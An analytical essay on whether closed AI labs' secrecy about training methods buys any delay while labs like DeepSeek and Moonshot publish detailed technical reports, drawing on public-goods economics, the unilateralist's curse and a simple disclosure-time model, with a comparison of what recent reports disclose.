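# Can AI Labs Keep Training Methods Secret if One Lab Publishes?

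## The argument that one publishing lab defeats the others' secrecy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest AI models but keep most of what they know about training them secret. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba describe their training in detailed public documents, as Meta did in earlier years. A closed lab is a developer that withholds both its models' parameters and its main training methods. A publishing lab is one that describes its methods publicly, whether or not it also gives its models away.

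Closed labs have a commercial reason to keep their training methods secret. Some of their leaders and supporters also argue that secrecy improves safety, because more people can build systems capable of catastrophic harm as the know-how spreads. A common objection is that secrecy can't serve this purpose while any capable developer keeps publishing, since a method has to be published only once for everyone to learn it. If the objection is right, closed labs give up the scientific benefits of openness without making anyone safer, and a government that wants to slow the spread of methods can do so only by persuading every capable developer to keep them secret.

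### Methods, weights and technical reports

A training method is any technique or design knowledge that improves how developers build or train a model. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use "algorithmic insight" to mean much the same thing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts these insights into three classes.

Training-time insights change what a developer trains or how. The 2022 "Chinchilla" result, for example, moved developers towards smaller networks and more text for the same amount of computing. Post-training insights improve a model after the main training phase, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses those predictions as the reward for adjusting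 the original model. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its results. With speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

The classes overlap. RAND lists mixture-of-experts designs, in which each input activates only part of the network, both as an architecture and as a way to run models efficiently. Counting inference methods as "training" methods also stretches the word, though less than it seems to, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of trial answers. Whatever makes a model more efficient to run therefore tends to make it more efficient to train.

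The definition excludes compute (the chips and their running time), data and weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also leave out public general knowledge, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The distinction between methods and weights matters most for secrecy. Someone who steals the weights can run the model the same day, while someone who steals a method still has to train a model but can use the method in every later one too. Weights fill a large file that a company can secure on a few servers, whereas a method is spread across code, slides, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with it, and it may be very small. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an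 overheard phone call. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

Publishing labs disclose their methods mainly through technical reports, which describe how a developer built a model and how the model scored on tests. Even a detailed report can leave out a great deal. In its report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that a description of the final method may contain little about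 the research that led to it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its data or full training code. The weights reveal the architecture, which users need to run the model, and sometimes other innovations. They do not reveal which documents the developer excluded from the training data, which experiments failed, or how the developer designed the rewards for reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has released all its models since R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, under the permissive MIT licence. That licence covers what users may do with the files, but it does not require a developer to publish a technical report or otherwise explain how it made them.

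### Why some want methods withheld

The safety case for secrecy rests on two properties of methods. One is that developers can reuse them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

The other is that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability for everyone who learns them. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a faster rate, though one broadly consistent with the earlier figures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*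 (2025) gives a 16- to 60-fold reduction a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. That analysis tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, so it probably counts more than methods in the strict sense. For example, a latecomer that trains on a stronger model's outputs, a practice known as distillation, would also look efficient.

The difference between these estimates matters a lot in practice. At a threefold saving, a capability that costs $100 million in compute today would cost about $33 million in a year, which is still a sum for large companies and states. At MIRI's rates, it would cost between $1.7 million and $6.3 million. More groups could afford that, which is a problem if the capability is dangerous, because some of them will have bad intentions or poor safeguards.

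Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference methods here because a small team can apply them to a model that someone else has trained and released. But they do not recommend secrecy. A technique that improves medical reasoning differs from one that makes weapons easier to build, and they call it highly contested whether spreading broadly useful methods does society more good or harm.

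Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had no such reservations. His *Situational Awareness* (2024), written with China in mind, is now the standard historical statement of the case. He estimated that methods were improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, again roughly threefold. On that trend, two years of secrets are worth a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years are worth one a hundred times larger. He also estimated that American export controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a single year of leaked methods would cancel the controls' effect. The secrets would keep their value because a lab could use them in "every training run in the future".

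He also thought that labs could protect their secrets. Only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, few enough for the lab to vet and monitor. Quantitative trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation. He thought open models were good in 2024 because the field had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Now that the leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected a few American companies to pull far ahead of the open models, provided their secrets did not leak. He feared leaks through espionage, poached staff, and talk at San Francisco parties.

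Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a related point about AI development as a whole, arguing that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anyone who accepts either argument has a reason to care about delays of even a few months.

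Closed labs act as if their methods are worth hiding. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Labs also tend to keep measurements secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that labs rarely share data on how well their successive models predict text, and OpenAI and Anthropic have only recently published such curves. This evidence doesn't show whether competition or safety is the stronger motive, because a company would want to deny rivals a few months' head start even if doing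 so made the public no safer.

### The objection in four premises

Someone can accept everything in the case for secrecy and still think the policy pointless. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. One full publication makes a method available to all.
2. At least one near-frontier developer, meaning one able to find or reproduce a leading lab's methods within months, publishes fully enough to be useful.
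3. That developer already knows, or soon finds, what the closed labs conceal.
4. Readers can use what it publishes.

Conclusion A: secrecy at closed labs buys no delay.

Conclusion B: only coordination among every near-frontier developer would buy any.

Under Premise 1, a shared secret resembles what economists call a weakest-link good, a benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least, so five careful labs cannot make up for one that publishes. The premise is hard to dispute if "full" is taken literally.

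The remaining premises are empirical, and each can be partly true. For example, a technical report can describe an architecture in full detail but cover the training data in a single paragraph. Premise 2 then holds for some methods but not others.

Premise 3 depends on rediscovery, which here includes finding a different method that does the same job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. How long the advantage lasts depends partly on whether outsiders can tell that there is something to look for. Anyone who used a reasoning model could see the general idea, which is that the model works through a problem at length before it answers, but rivals get no such hint about a training trick that has no visible effect on a model's behaviour.

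As for premise 4, a reader who understands a method perfectly can still apply it only with enough compute, data and engineering talent. RAND adds, in the objection's favour, that a thief without those resources could sell the method to someone who has them. If the method is published, no sale is needed, because the better-resourced party can read it directly.

### Who has said something close to it

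People still repeat three statements from 2023 and 2024 that come close to this objection, though none contains the whole argument.

The earliest version of the argument came from inside Google. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated a memo there in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. "We have no secret sauce," Sernau wrote. He argued that researchers were constantly leaving Google for other companies, so Google should assume that its rivals knew whatever it knew, and that until it stemmed that loss "secrecy is a moot point". He also argued that research had become so cheap that outsiders were exploring more ideas than Google could, and he listed chatbots that small groups had produced for $100 to $300 each and that came close to the commercial ones in some comparisons.

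Sernau's argument differs from the one about publishing labs because, in his account, methods spread through people and independent research, without any company having to publish. His evidence is also weaker than it looked at the time. Much of the work in the memo started from LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked that March. That work shows what volunteers could do with a model that a large company had already paid to train, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could have trained one themselves. Patel and Ahmad, of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in a preface to the memo that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

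Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, came closer to premise 3 in a Chinese interview of July 2024, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. DeepSeek had recently published multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the transformer's central component that cut memory use to 5 to 13 percent of the usual level. Asked whether competitors would copy it, Liang answered that, with disruptive technologies, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and gained respect and talent, while its real protection was a team that could keep innovating.

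Supporters of the objection seldom quote what he said later in the same conversation: "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about twice the computing of the world's leaders because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data, for a total of four times as much. Some of that gap may have come from experience that no paper could convey, rather than from secrecy. Still, if the head of the most prominent publishing lab thought in mid-2024 that Chinese labs needed four times the computing, then the leaders' knowledge had not yet reached everybody, and even temporary secrecy can provide a useful delay.

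Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in the same month. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because foreign states are good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. He also argued that in such a competitive field a company gives away little by releasing any one model. He was writing about the theft of weights rather than the publication of training methods, so the essay supports the objection only by analogy. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that he now cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for more caution about releases. This change does not refute what he wrote in 2024, but it bears on premise 2, which rests on company policies that a chief executive can reverse.

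Amodei takes the other side, though he grants much of premise 3. At the CFR event he said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. He still asked the US government for more help in protecting the labs' secrets from industrial spies, who he thought might already be succeeding. These positions are consistent if a rival that can match a lab's inventions still needs time to do so, and that time is valuable. Aschenbrenner would presumably agree. Both men disagree with Liang mostly about how much a temporary advantage is worth.

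### Where conclusions A and B part ways

Conclusion A is that the delay is zero. This follows only if the publishing lab already knows what the closed labs know and immediately publishes all of it to readers who can use it. The word "soon" in premise 3 already implies some delay, and people who reject A usually have that delay in mind. Conclusion B is about who would have to cooperate, and much of it can be true even if A is false.

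Suppose there are six near-frontier developers, five closed and one publishing. A closed lab finds a method in January. The publishing lab finds it independently in September and describes it that month in a technical report that anyone can follow. Everyone who could not have found the method alone has waited eight months, so A is false. The other four closed labs contributed to the delay, since any of them might have found the method in March and published it then. But even if the five closed labs tripled their spending on security, the method would still come out in September. So B is still partly true, because the closed labs cannot extend the delay without the publishing lab's cooperation.

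The four premises also do not fully establish B. They imply that the publishing lab's silence is necessary for a longer delay, but it might not be sufficient. Even if all six developers agreed to stop publishing, researchers would still change jobs and universities would still do their own research. If Sernau's account of 2023 were right, departing staff would weaken such an agreement by taking the methods with them.

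## Weakest-link goods and a model of the delay secrecy buys

A public good, such as national defence, is something that its supplier can't stop anyone from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. If the spread of a dangerous method makes everyone less safe, keeping the method secret is also a public good. How much protection this gives depends on how each lab's secrecy combines with that of the others.

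### Dykes and silence

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that the supply of a public good isn't always the sum of individual contributions. It is for climate change, where a tonne of carbon that one country doesn't emit counts as much as a tonne from any other. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts. Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The lowest dyke determines how safe they all are, because once the sea comes over it the whole island floods, as Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. One country that deflects an asteroid saves all the others, and a weaker attempt by another country adds nothing.

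If xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what everyone receives, then X is the sum of the xᵢ in the ordinary case, their minimum for a weakest-link good and their maximum for a best-shot good. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also described cases between the sum and the minimum. He ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

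If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If w₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, it is a weakest-link good. If the weights decline gradually, every contribution helps but the smallest counts most. Secrecy about training methods is closer to this last case than to a pure weakest-link good, as the example below shows.

Weakest-link goods have an advantage over ordinary ones because people gain nothing by free riding. An islander who skimps on his dyke floods himself along with his neighbours. Brooks reproduces a textbook version in which two people each choose whether to give up 1 to contribute. Each receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. If both contribute, each ends up 1 ahead, and neither would gain by stopping. But someone who contributes alone loses 1, so a person who expects the other to hold back will hold back too, which makes it stable for both to contribute or for neither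 to.

Hirshleifer expected people to reach the good outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects choose one after another and found strong support for the prediction that free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods. An economics blog post, *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), is gloomier about the experiments as a whole, reporting that people usually end up with low dykes because they expect others to build low ones. Taking turns probably made cooperation easier for Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects, since a later player could see what an earlier one had done. Labs can't see this about each other, because a lab that is silent about a method looks the same as one that has never thought of it.

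Labs that expect secrecy to fail can therefore help cause that failure. A lab that expects its rivals to publish has little safety reason to keep its own methods secret. Its commercial reason is less affected, because a short head start can be profitable even if the methods then become public.

Brooks thought the island illustrated the theory poorly. A landowner could build a dyke around all of his land, including the side facing his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. AI has a partial equivalent, since a bank or a government can strengthen its own defences against misuse whatever the labs publish. The better these defences work, the less safety depends on the least careful lab.

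Secrecy also differs from dykes in that a lab contributes by not publishing, whereas a landowner contributes by building something. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, put goods that depend on refraining from an action in a separate category, "mutual restraint". Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduces Barrett's table, which gives examples including nuclear non-proliferation and bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research. Restraint requires no shared financing, but agreements about it are hard to enforce. The table also lists knowledge as a "single best effort" good, Barrett's term for best-shot. A published training method fits that description well, because one lab's paper can make the method available to the whole world.

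Collective secrecy is therefore a mutual-restraint good, and it is close to a weakest-link good because it depends mainly on the lab that shows the least restraint. Preventing leaks differs from restraint because it takes money and work. It resembles securing nuclear materials, which Barrett classed as a weakest-link good. Barrett warned in *Cross-Cutting Issues* that a treaty may be the wrong tool for weakest-link goods, because countries join treaties voluntarily and these goods require everyone to take part. If conclusion B is right, anyone who wants a longer delay faces the same difficulty.

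Secrecy also may not be a good at all. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) accepted most of the scheme but objected to applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Many people have no opinion about such bans, and others oppose them. Anomaly wanted to distinguish outcomes that people collectively desire from those that are desirable according to some moral theory. The objection applies to training methods, where RAND's researchers regard the benefit of restricting broadly useful techniques as contested. A lab that publishes because it believes openness does more good than harm isn't free riding.

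### The unilateralist's curse

Even labs that cared only about the common good would publish too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The scientist most optimistic about publishing decided for the whole group, and in a larger group the most optimistic member is more likely to be badly wrong.

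In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an act, such as publishing. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If the act is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, then the probability that at least one person acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose ten labs hold a secret and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The risk also rises quickly in small groups. If an action's harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates of its value (one standard deviation, with normally distributed errors), one person will wrongly take it about 16 percent of the time, but at least one member of a group of four will do so about half the time.

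The same arithmetic applies when any one member can spoil something that requires everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Publishing is an initiative from the publisher's point of view, but it amounts to a veto for those who wanted the secret kept.

They propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they describe three ways to do this. The simplest is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They acknowledge that this works badly for secrets, because sharing the relevant information may be the act in dispute. A lab can't easily ask its competitors whether a method is too dangerous to publish without telling them what the method is.

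Another remedy comes from auctions, where the winner tends to have overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Someone considering publication can likewise estimate what publishing is probably worth, assuming that everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both have a spread of one unit, each of two people should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. A person can follow this rule without talking to anyone, but needs a rough idea of how many others face the same choice.

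The last remedy changes who decides, without trying to change anyone's beliefs. The group can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or have each member guess how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February. Some scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for material especially easy to misuse. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law only shifts the problem to countries, since the country with the most favourable view of an act will allow it. An American rule against publishing training methods would have this weakness if Chinese labs remained free to publish.

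All three remedies assume that the publisher made a mistake about something everyone values. A publisher may instead know all the arguments and still disagree about how large the risk is or how much openness is worth. Robert Aumann's theorem rules out lasting disagreement between perfectly rational people who start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's conclusions, but Bostrom and colleagues concede that assuming identical priors is problematic. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that publishing brought his company respect and talent. If he wanted those things for their own sake, telling him that he was the most optimistic member of the group would give him no reason to stop. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case in which five nations could each alter the climate and four agree to abide by a vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They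 suggest that the four might fairly exclude it, which would punish the fifth nation without stopping it.

Unilateral action can also be good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, stresses that they themselves doubted whether conformity would have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. They answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that deference to authority may have offset the curse in earlier centuries. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether a lab that publishes a particular method is acting more like Ellsberg or the scientist at the conference.

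### A lab can publish only what it knows

The formula for the curse depends on how many holders a secret has. If one holder publishes everything as a matter of policy, its probability of publishing is close to 1 and the secret's chance of survival is close to 0, however discreet the others are. This is the shortest form of the futility objection, but it leaves out premise 3, that a publishing lab isn't a holder until it has found the method and so can't reveal it before then.

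Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the effect of a disclosure depends on what people would have learned without it, which they call "counterfactual possession". A would-be attacker might discover the knowledge independently, get it from another attacker, or read it when a different group publishes it. The more likely any of these is, the less difference a given publication makes. An attacker must also be able to absorb and apply the knowledge, so publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to have made it themselves.

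Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the debate with GPT-2, a text-generating model whose larger versions OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Their work showed that a malicious group could have rebuilt the model. But OpenAI had already described how GPT-2 worked, so the students had to reproduce a published design rather than discover a concealed one. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many groups may be able to recreate a model from a paper, although very few could have come up with the ideas in it.

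Shevlane and Dafoe reject one use of their own concept, the common argument among researchers that publishing does no harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This makes sense as advice to people who share a norm, since otherwise each could justify publishing by saying that others will, and all of them would publish. But a closed lab can't use it to estimate how much delay its silence will produce, because the publishing labs may not adopt the norm. That estimate has to include what the other labs would publish.

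### The delay formula

Suppose a closed lab finds a method at time zero and keeps it secret. Publishing lab number 1 finds the method, or another that does the same job, after R₁ months and takes a further L₁ months to publish it. Lab number 2 takes R₂ and L₂ months, and so on. The method might also leak to the public, after K months. It becomes public at whichever of these times comes first:

T = min(K, R₁ + L₁, R₂ + L₂, …)

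Had the first lab been open, it would have published after some lag of its own, L₀. The secrecy delay is the difference:

secrecy delay = T − L₀

If T is smaller than L₀, the delay is zero, because someone else would have disclosed the method before the first lab did.

We can estimate the delay by assuming that each publishing lab takes 12 months on average to rediscover the method, that a leak also takes 12 months on average, and that labs publish at once, so all the lags are zero. We also assume that the times to these events are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of discovery in the coming month doesn't depend on how long the method has already been secret. With n publishing labs there are n + 1 routes to disclosure, counting leaks, and each has a rate of one disclosure per 12 months. The rates of independent exponential events add up, so the expected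 time until the first disclosure is 12/(n + 1) months.

| Publishing labs | Expected months until disclosure | Months gained when one more lab stops publishing | Chance that the method is still secret after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | – | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 14% |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 37% |

If all four publishing labs stop publishing, the delay grows by 9.6 months, and 6 of those come from the last lab to stop. This supports the intuition behind conclusion B, since persuading the first three labs adds much less delay than persuading the fourth. But persuading the first three still lengthens the delay from 2.4 months to 6. On these assumptions, conclusion A is false even when all four labs publish, although a delay of 2.4 months may be too short to matter much.

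The gains of 6, 2, 1 and 0.6 months are Hirshleifer's declining weights. If secrecy were a pure weakest-link good, the last withdrawal would add all 9.6 months and the others would add none, whereas if it were an ordinary sum, each withdrawal would add 2.4 months.

The model also estimates how much closed labs add to the delay. In a case like the earlier one, with five closed developers and one publisher, the expected delay is 6 months when one of the closed labs finds a method. If the other four closed labs also published, making five publishers, the expected delay would be 2 months, so their secrecy triples it.

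### Leaks, lags and shelf life

Getting every lab to stop publishing gains more time when methods leak slowly. The 12 months assumed for leaks is a round number, but it has some support from other industries. In the 1980s, the economist Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that detailed information about a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. AI labs may do better or worse. If leaks took only 3 months on average, the method would stay secret for 2.4 months with one publishing lab and 3 months with none, so getting the last lab to stop would add less than three weeks. If leaks took five years, it would lengthen the expected delay from 10 months to 60. An agreement among all developers not to publish therefore makes little sense unless they can also keep secrets from leaking.

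Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give some reason for pessimism. The experts they consulted rated spying through human contacts, and weaknesses in a lab's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of resources. However, a spy who steals a method usually doesn't want to publish it, so theft can give one rival the method long before it becomes public. The secrecy delay then overstates how long that rival lacked the method, but may still be right for everyone else.

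A slow publisher adds to the secrecy delay only if it is slower than the first lab would have been. Suppose that every lab, including the first, needs three months to write up a method. With one publishing lab, the expected time to disclosure rises from 6 months to 7.3. But the first lab would also have needed three months, so the secrecy delay falls from 6 months to about 4.7. This is more than 7.3 minus 3 because a leak within the first three months counts as no delay rather than a negative one.

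The formula also treats every month of secrecy as equally valuable, which is wrong for a method that goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an insight gives its holder an advantage. Shelf life depends on how soon someone else discovers the same insight, which the model already includes, and on how soon general progress supersedes it. Suppose better methods replace the concealed one after 24 months on average. Then the method is expected to stay both secret and up to date for 4.8 months if one lab publishes and 8 months if none does. When the last publishing lab stops, the expected gain is therefore 3.2 useful months, rather than the 6 months calculated before.

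That adjustment is probably right for a race between leading labs. It is less clearly right for preventing misuse, because a technique the leaders have abandoned could still save a lot of money for a group several years behind them. Keeping a technique secret may therefore still help safety after the secret has lost its commercial value.

### When several labs find the same thing at once

The least realistic assumption in the example is that labs make discoveries independently. Researchers at different companies read the same papers, work on similar chips and run into the same obstacles. Visible advances, such as the first reasoning models, also give them all the same hint on the same day. If a publishing lab finds a method soon after such a hint, the others are likely to find it at about the same time.

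In the extreme case, all the publishing labs make each discovery at the same moment. The expected time to disclosure is then 6 months whether four labs publish or only one, and it rises to 12 months when the last one stops. Secrecy is a true weakest-link good in this case because the earlier withdrawals add no delay.

A milder case is more plausible. Suppose each publishing lab still needs 12 months on average, but half of its chance of success in any month comes from events that give all the publishing labs the method at once, and the other half comes from its own work. The expected time to disclosure is then 3.4 months with four publishing labs, 4 with three, 4.8 with two, 6 with one and, as before, 12 with none. The number of publishing labs matters less than it did when their chances were independent and four of them cut the time to 2.4 months. The difference between one publishing lab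 and none is as large as before.

Correlation thus weakens conclusion A and strengthens conclusion B. It lengthens the delay closed labs can expect when there are many publishers, because the publishers partly duplicate each other's work. It also reduces what a campaign to persuade some of them could achieve. The size of both effects depends on real rediscovery times and how closely they cluster, which the model can't supply.

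### A constant lag and a widening gap

If a lab always hides each new method for six months, outsiders know what it knew six months earlier, and its lead does not grow from year to year. Suppose the lab finds two methods a month. After six months it has twelve that outsiders lack. From then on, two old methods become public each month while the lab finds two new ones, so the number of secret methods stays at twelve.

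If the last publishing lab then stopped publishing and the delay doubled to a year, the stock would grow to twenty-four and stay there. The lead would increase once, by six months. It would keep growing only if each new method had a longer delay than the one before, or if some methods stayed secret permanently.

This limits Leopold Aschenbrenner's calculation that two years of secrets are worth a computing cluster ten times larger. The figure follows from his assumptions, but a lab has two years of secrets only if each one lasts two years. At his rate of progress, roughly threefold a year, methods that are six months old need about 1.7 times as much computing for the same result, and year-old methods need three times as much. Methods that are 2.4 months old need about 25 percent more.

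A constant lag in months can still mean a widening gap in capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold yearly progress in methods, this makes "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how well developers use it, grow about fifteenfold a year. If a leader has 100 units of effective compute, a follower with the same chips but six-month-old methods has about 58, a difference of 42. A year later the leader has 1,500 and the follower about 870, so the difference is more than 600 although the ratio hasn't changed. Whether the ratio or the difference matters depends on the task. On a test where each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, the follower would trail by the same margin in both years.

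The ratio grows if progress speeds up, so a six-month delay that is a minor handicap in one period can be a serious one in another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction in required computing. At that rate, a follower six months behind would need 4 to 8 times as much computing as the leader, if the whole reduction came from methods the follower lacked.

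The lag in months could also grow if the concealed methods help the leader make further discoveries. A lab with better AI systems can use them in its own research, so publishing labs without those systems may take longer to rediscover each new method than the last. But publishing labs also use AI in their research, and if their systems improve fast enough, rediscovery could become quicker instead.

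## What published technical reports contain and leave out

Premise 2 is that at least one near-frontier developer publishes fully enough to be useful. The best test is to read what the publishing labs have released. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is the oldest report compared here. DeepSeek published its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024 and its R1 paper in January 2025, with a fuller version of the R1 paper in *Nature* that September. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* is from May 2025. The two most recent reports are *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Moonshot's 47-page *Kimi K3* (July 2026).

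In the table below, tokens are the word fragments that a model processes and generates. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW is the usual one, and Muon is newer. DPO adjusts a model according to which of two answers people prefer, while GRPO uses each answer's score relative to other answers to the same question.

| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 |
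|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full | Full | Full | Full | Nearly full |
| Optimiser and settings | AdamW, with values | AdamW, with values; many of R1's settings only in *Nature* | Few values | Muon and AdamW, with values | A variant of Muon; outline of the schedule |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 36 trillion | 33 trillion | Withheld |
| Data sources and mix | Shares of four broad types | Categories | Categories; 119 languages | Categories | Corpora withheld |
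| Reinforcement learning | None in the final recipe; DPO instead | GRPO | GRPO | GRPO for specialist models, then distillation | Nine specialist models, then distillation |
| Rewards and environments | Reward model described, not released | Rules for maths and code; reward models for other tasks | 3,995 checkable problems, not released | Reward models for each domain; sandbox system described | Sandbox software released; reward models withheld |
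| Infrastructure code | Described | Key components released | Hardly covered | Described at length | Three components released |
| Compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3; 147,000 for R1 | Withheld | No GPU-hours in the training setup | Withheld |
| Failed experiments | A few | Two for R1 | Hardly any | A few | A few comparisons |

Meta and Alibaba have disclosed less about some later flagships. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card, a short summary of a model's specifications and scores. The post mentioned a technique called MetaP for choosing training settings but did not explain how it worked. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a survey of model designs, lists the attention layout of a flagship of the same size and month, presumably this one,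 as undisclosed.

### Designs that outsiders can rebuild

DeepSeek describes V4's design and settings almost completely. For V4-Pro, the larger of the two versions, it gives the number of layers (61), the number of specialised sub-networks, or "experts", in a layer (384, of which 6 are active for each token), the peak learning rate (2.0 × 10⁻⁴) and the length of text at each stage of training.

The V4 report also explains how DeepSeek dealt with a problem that outsiders would never have seen. During training, V4's error rate sometimes jumped, and restarting from an earlier point helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose the experts using slightly older weights than the rest of the network used. This made training about 20 percent slower, so DeepSeek's system turned it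 on only after a jump and later turned it off again. The other remedy was to keep certain values between −10 and 10. DeepSeek admitted that it did not fully understand why either remedy worked.

This is strong evidence for premise 2. A closed lab would have good reason to hide such fixes, because they are expensive to discover and don't show in the finished model's behaviour.

Moonshot's account of K3 goes into similar depth. In an ordinary transformer, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of memory and computation. K3 avoids this in 69 of its 93 layers by using Kimi Delta Attention. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains the method step by step. In these layers, each attention head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is. When a new token arrives, the head fades the old contents, erases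 what it had stored under a similar label, and writes in the new information. A table of fixed size loses detail, so the other 24 layers look back over the whole text.

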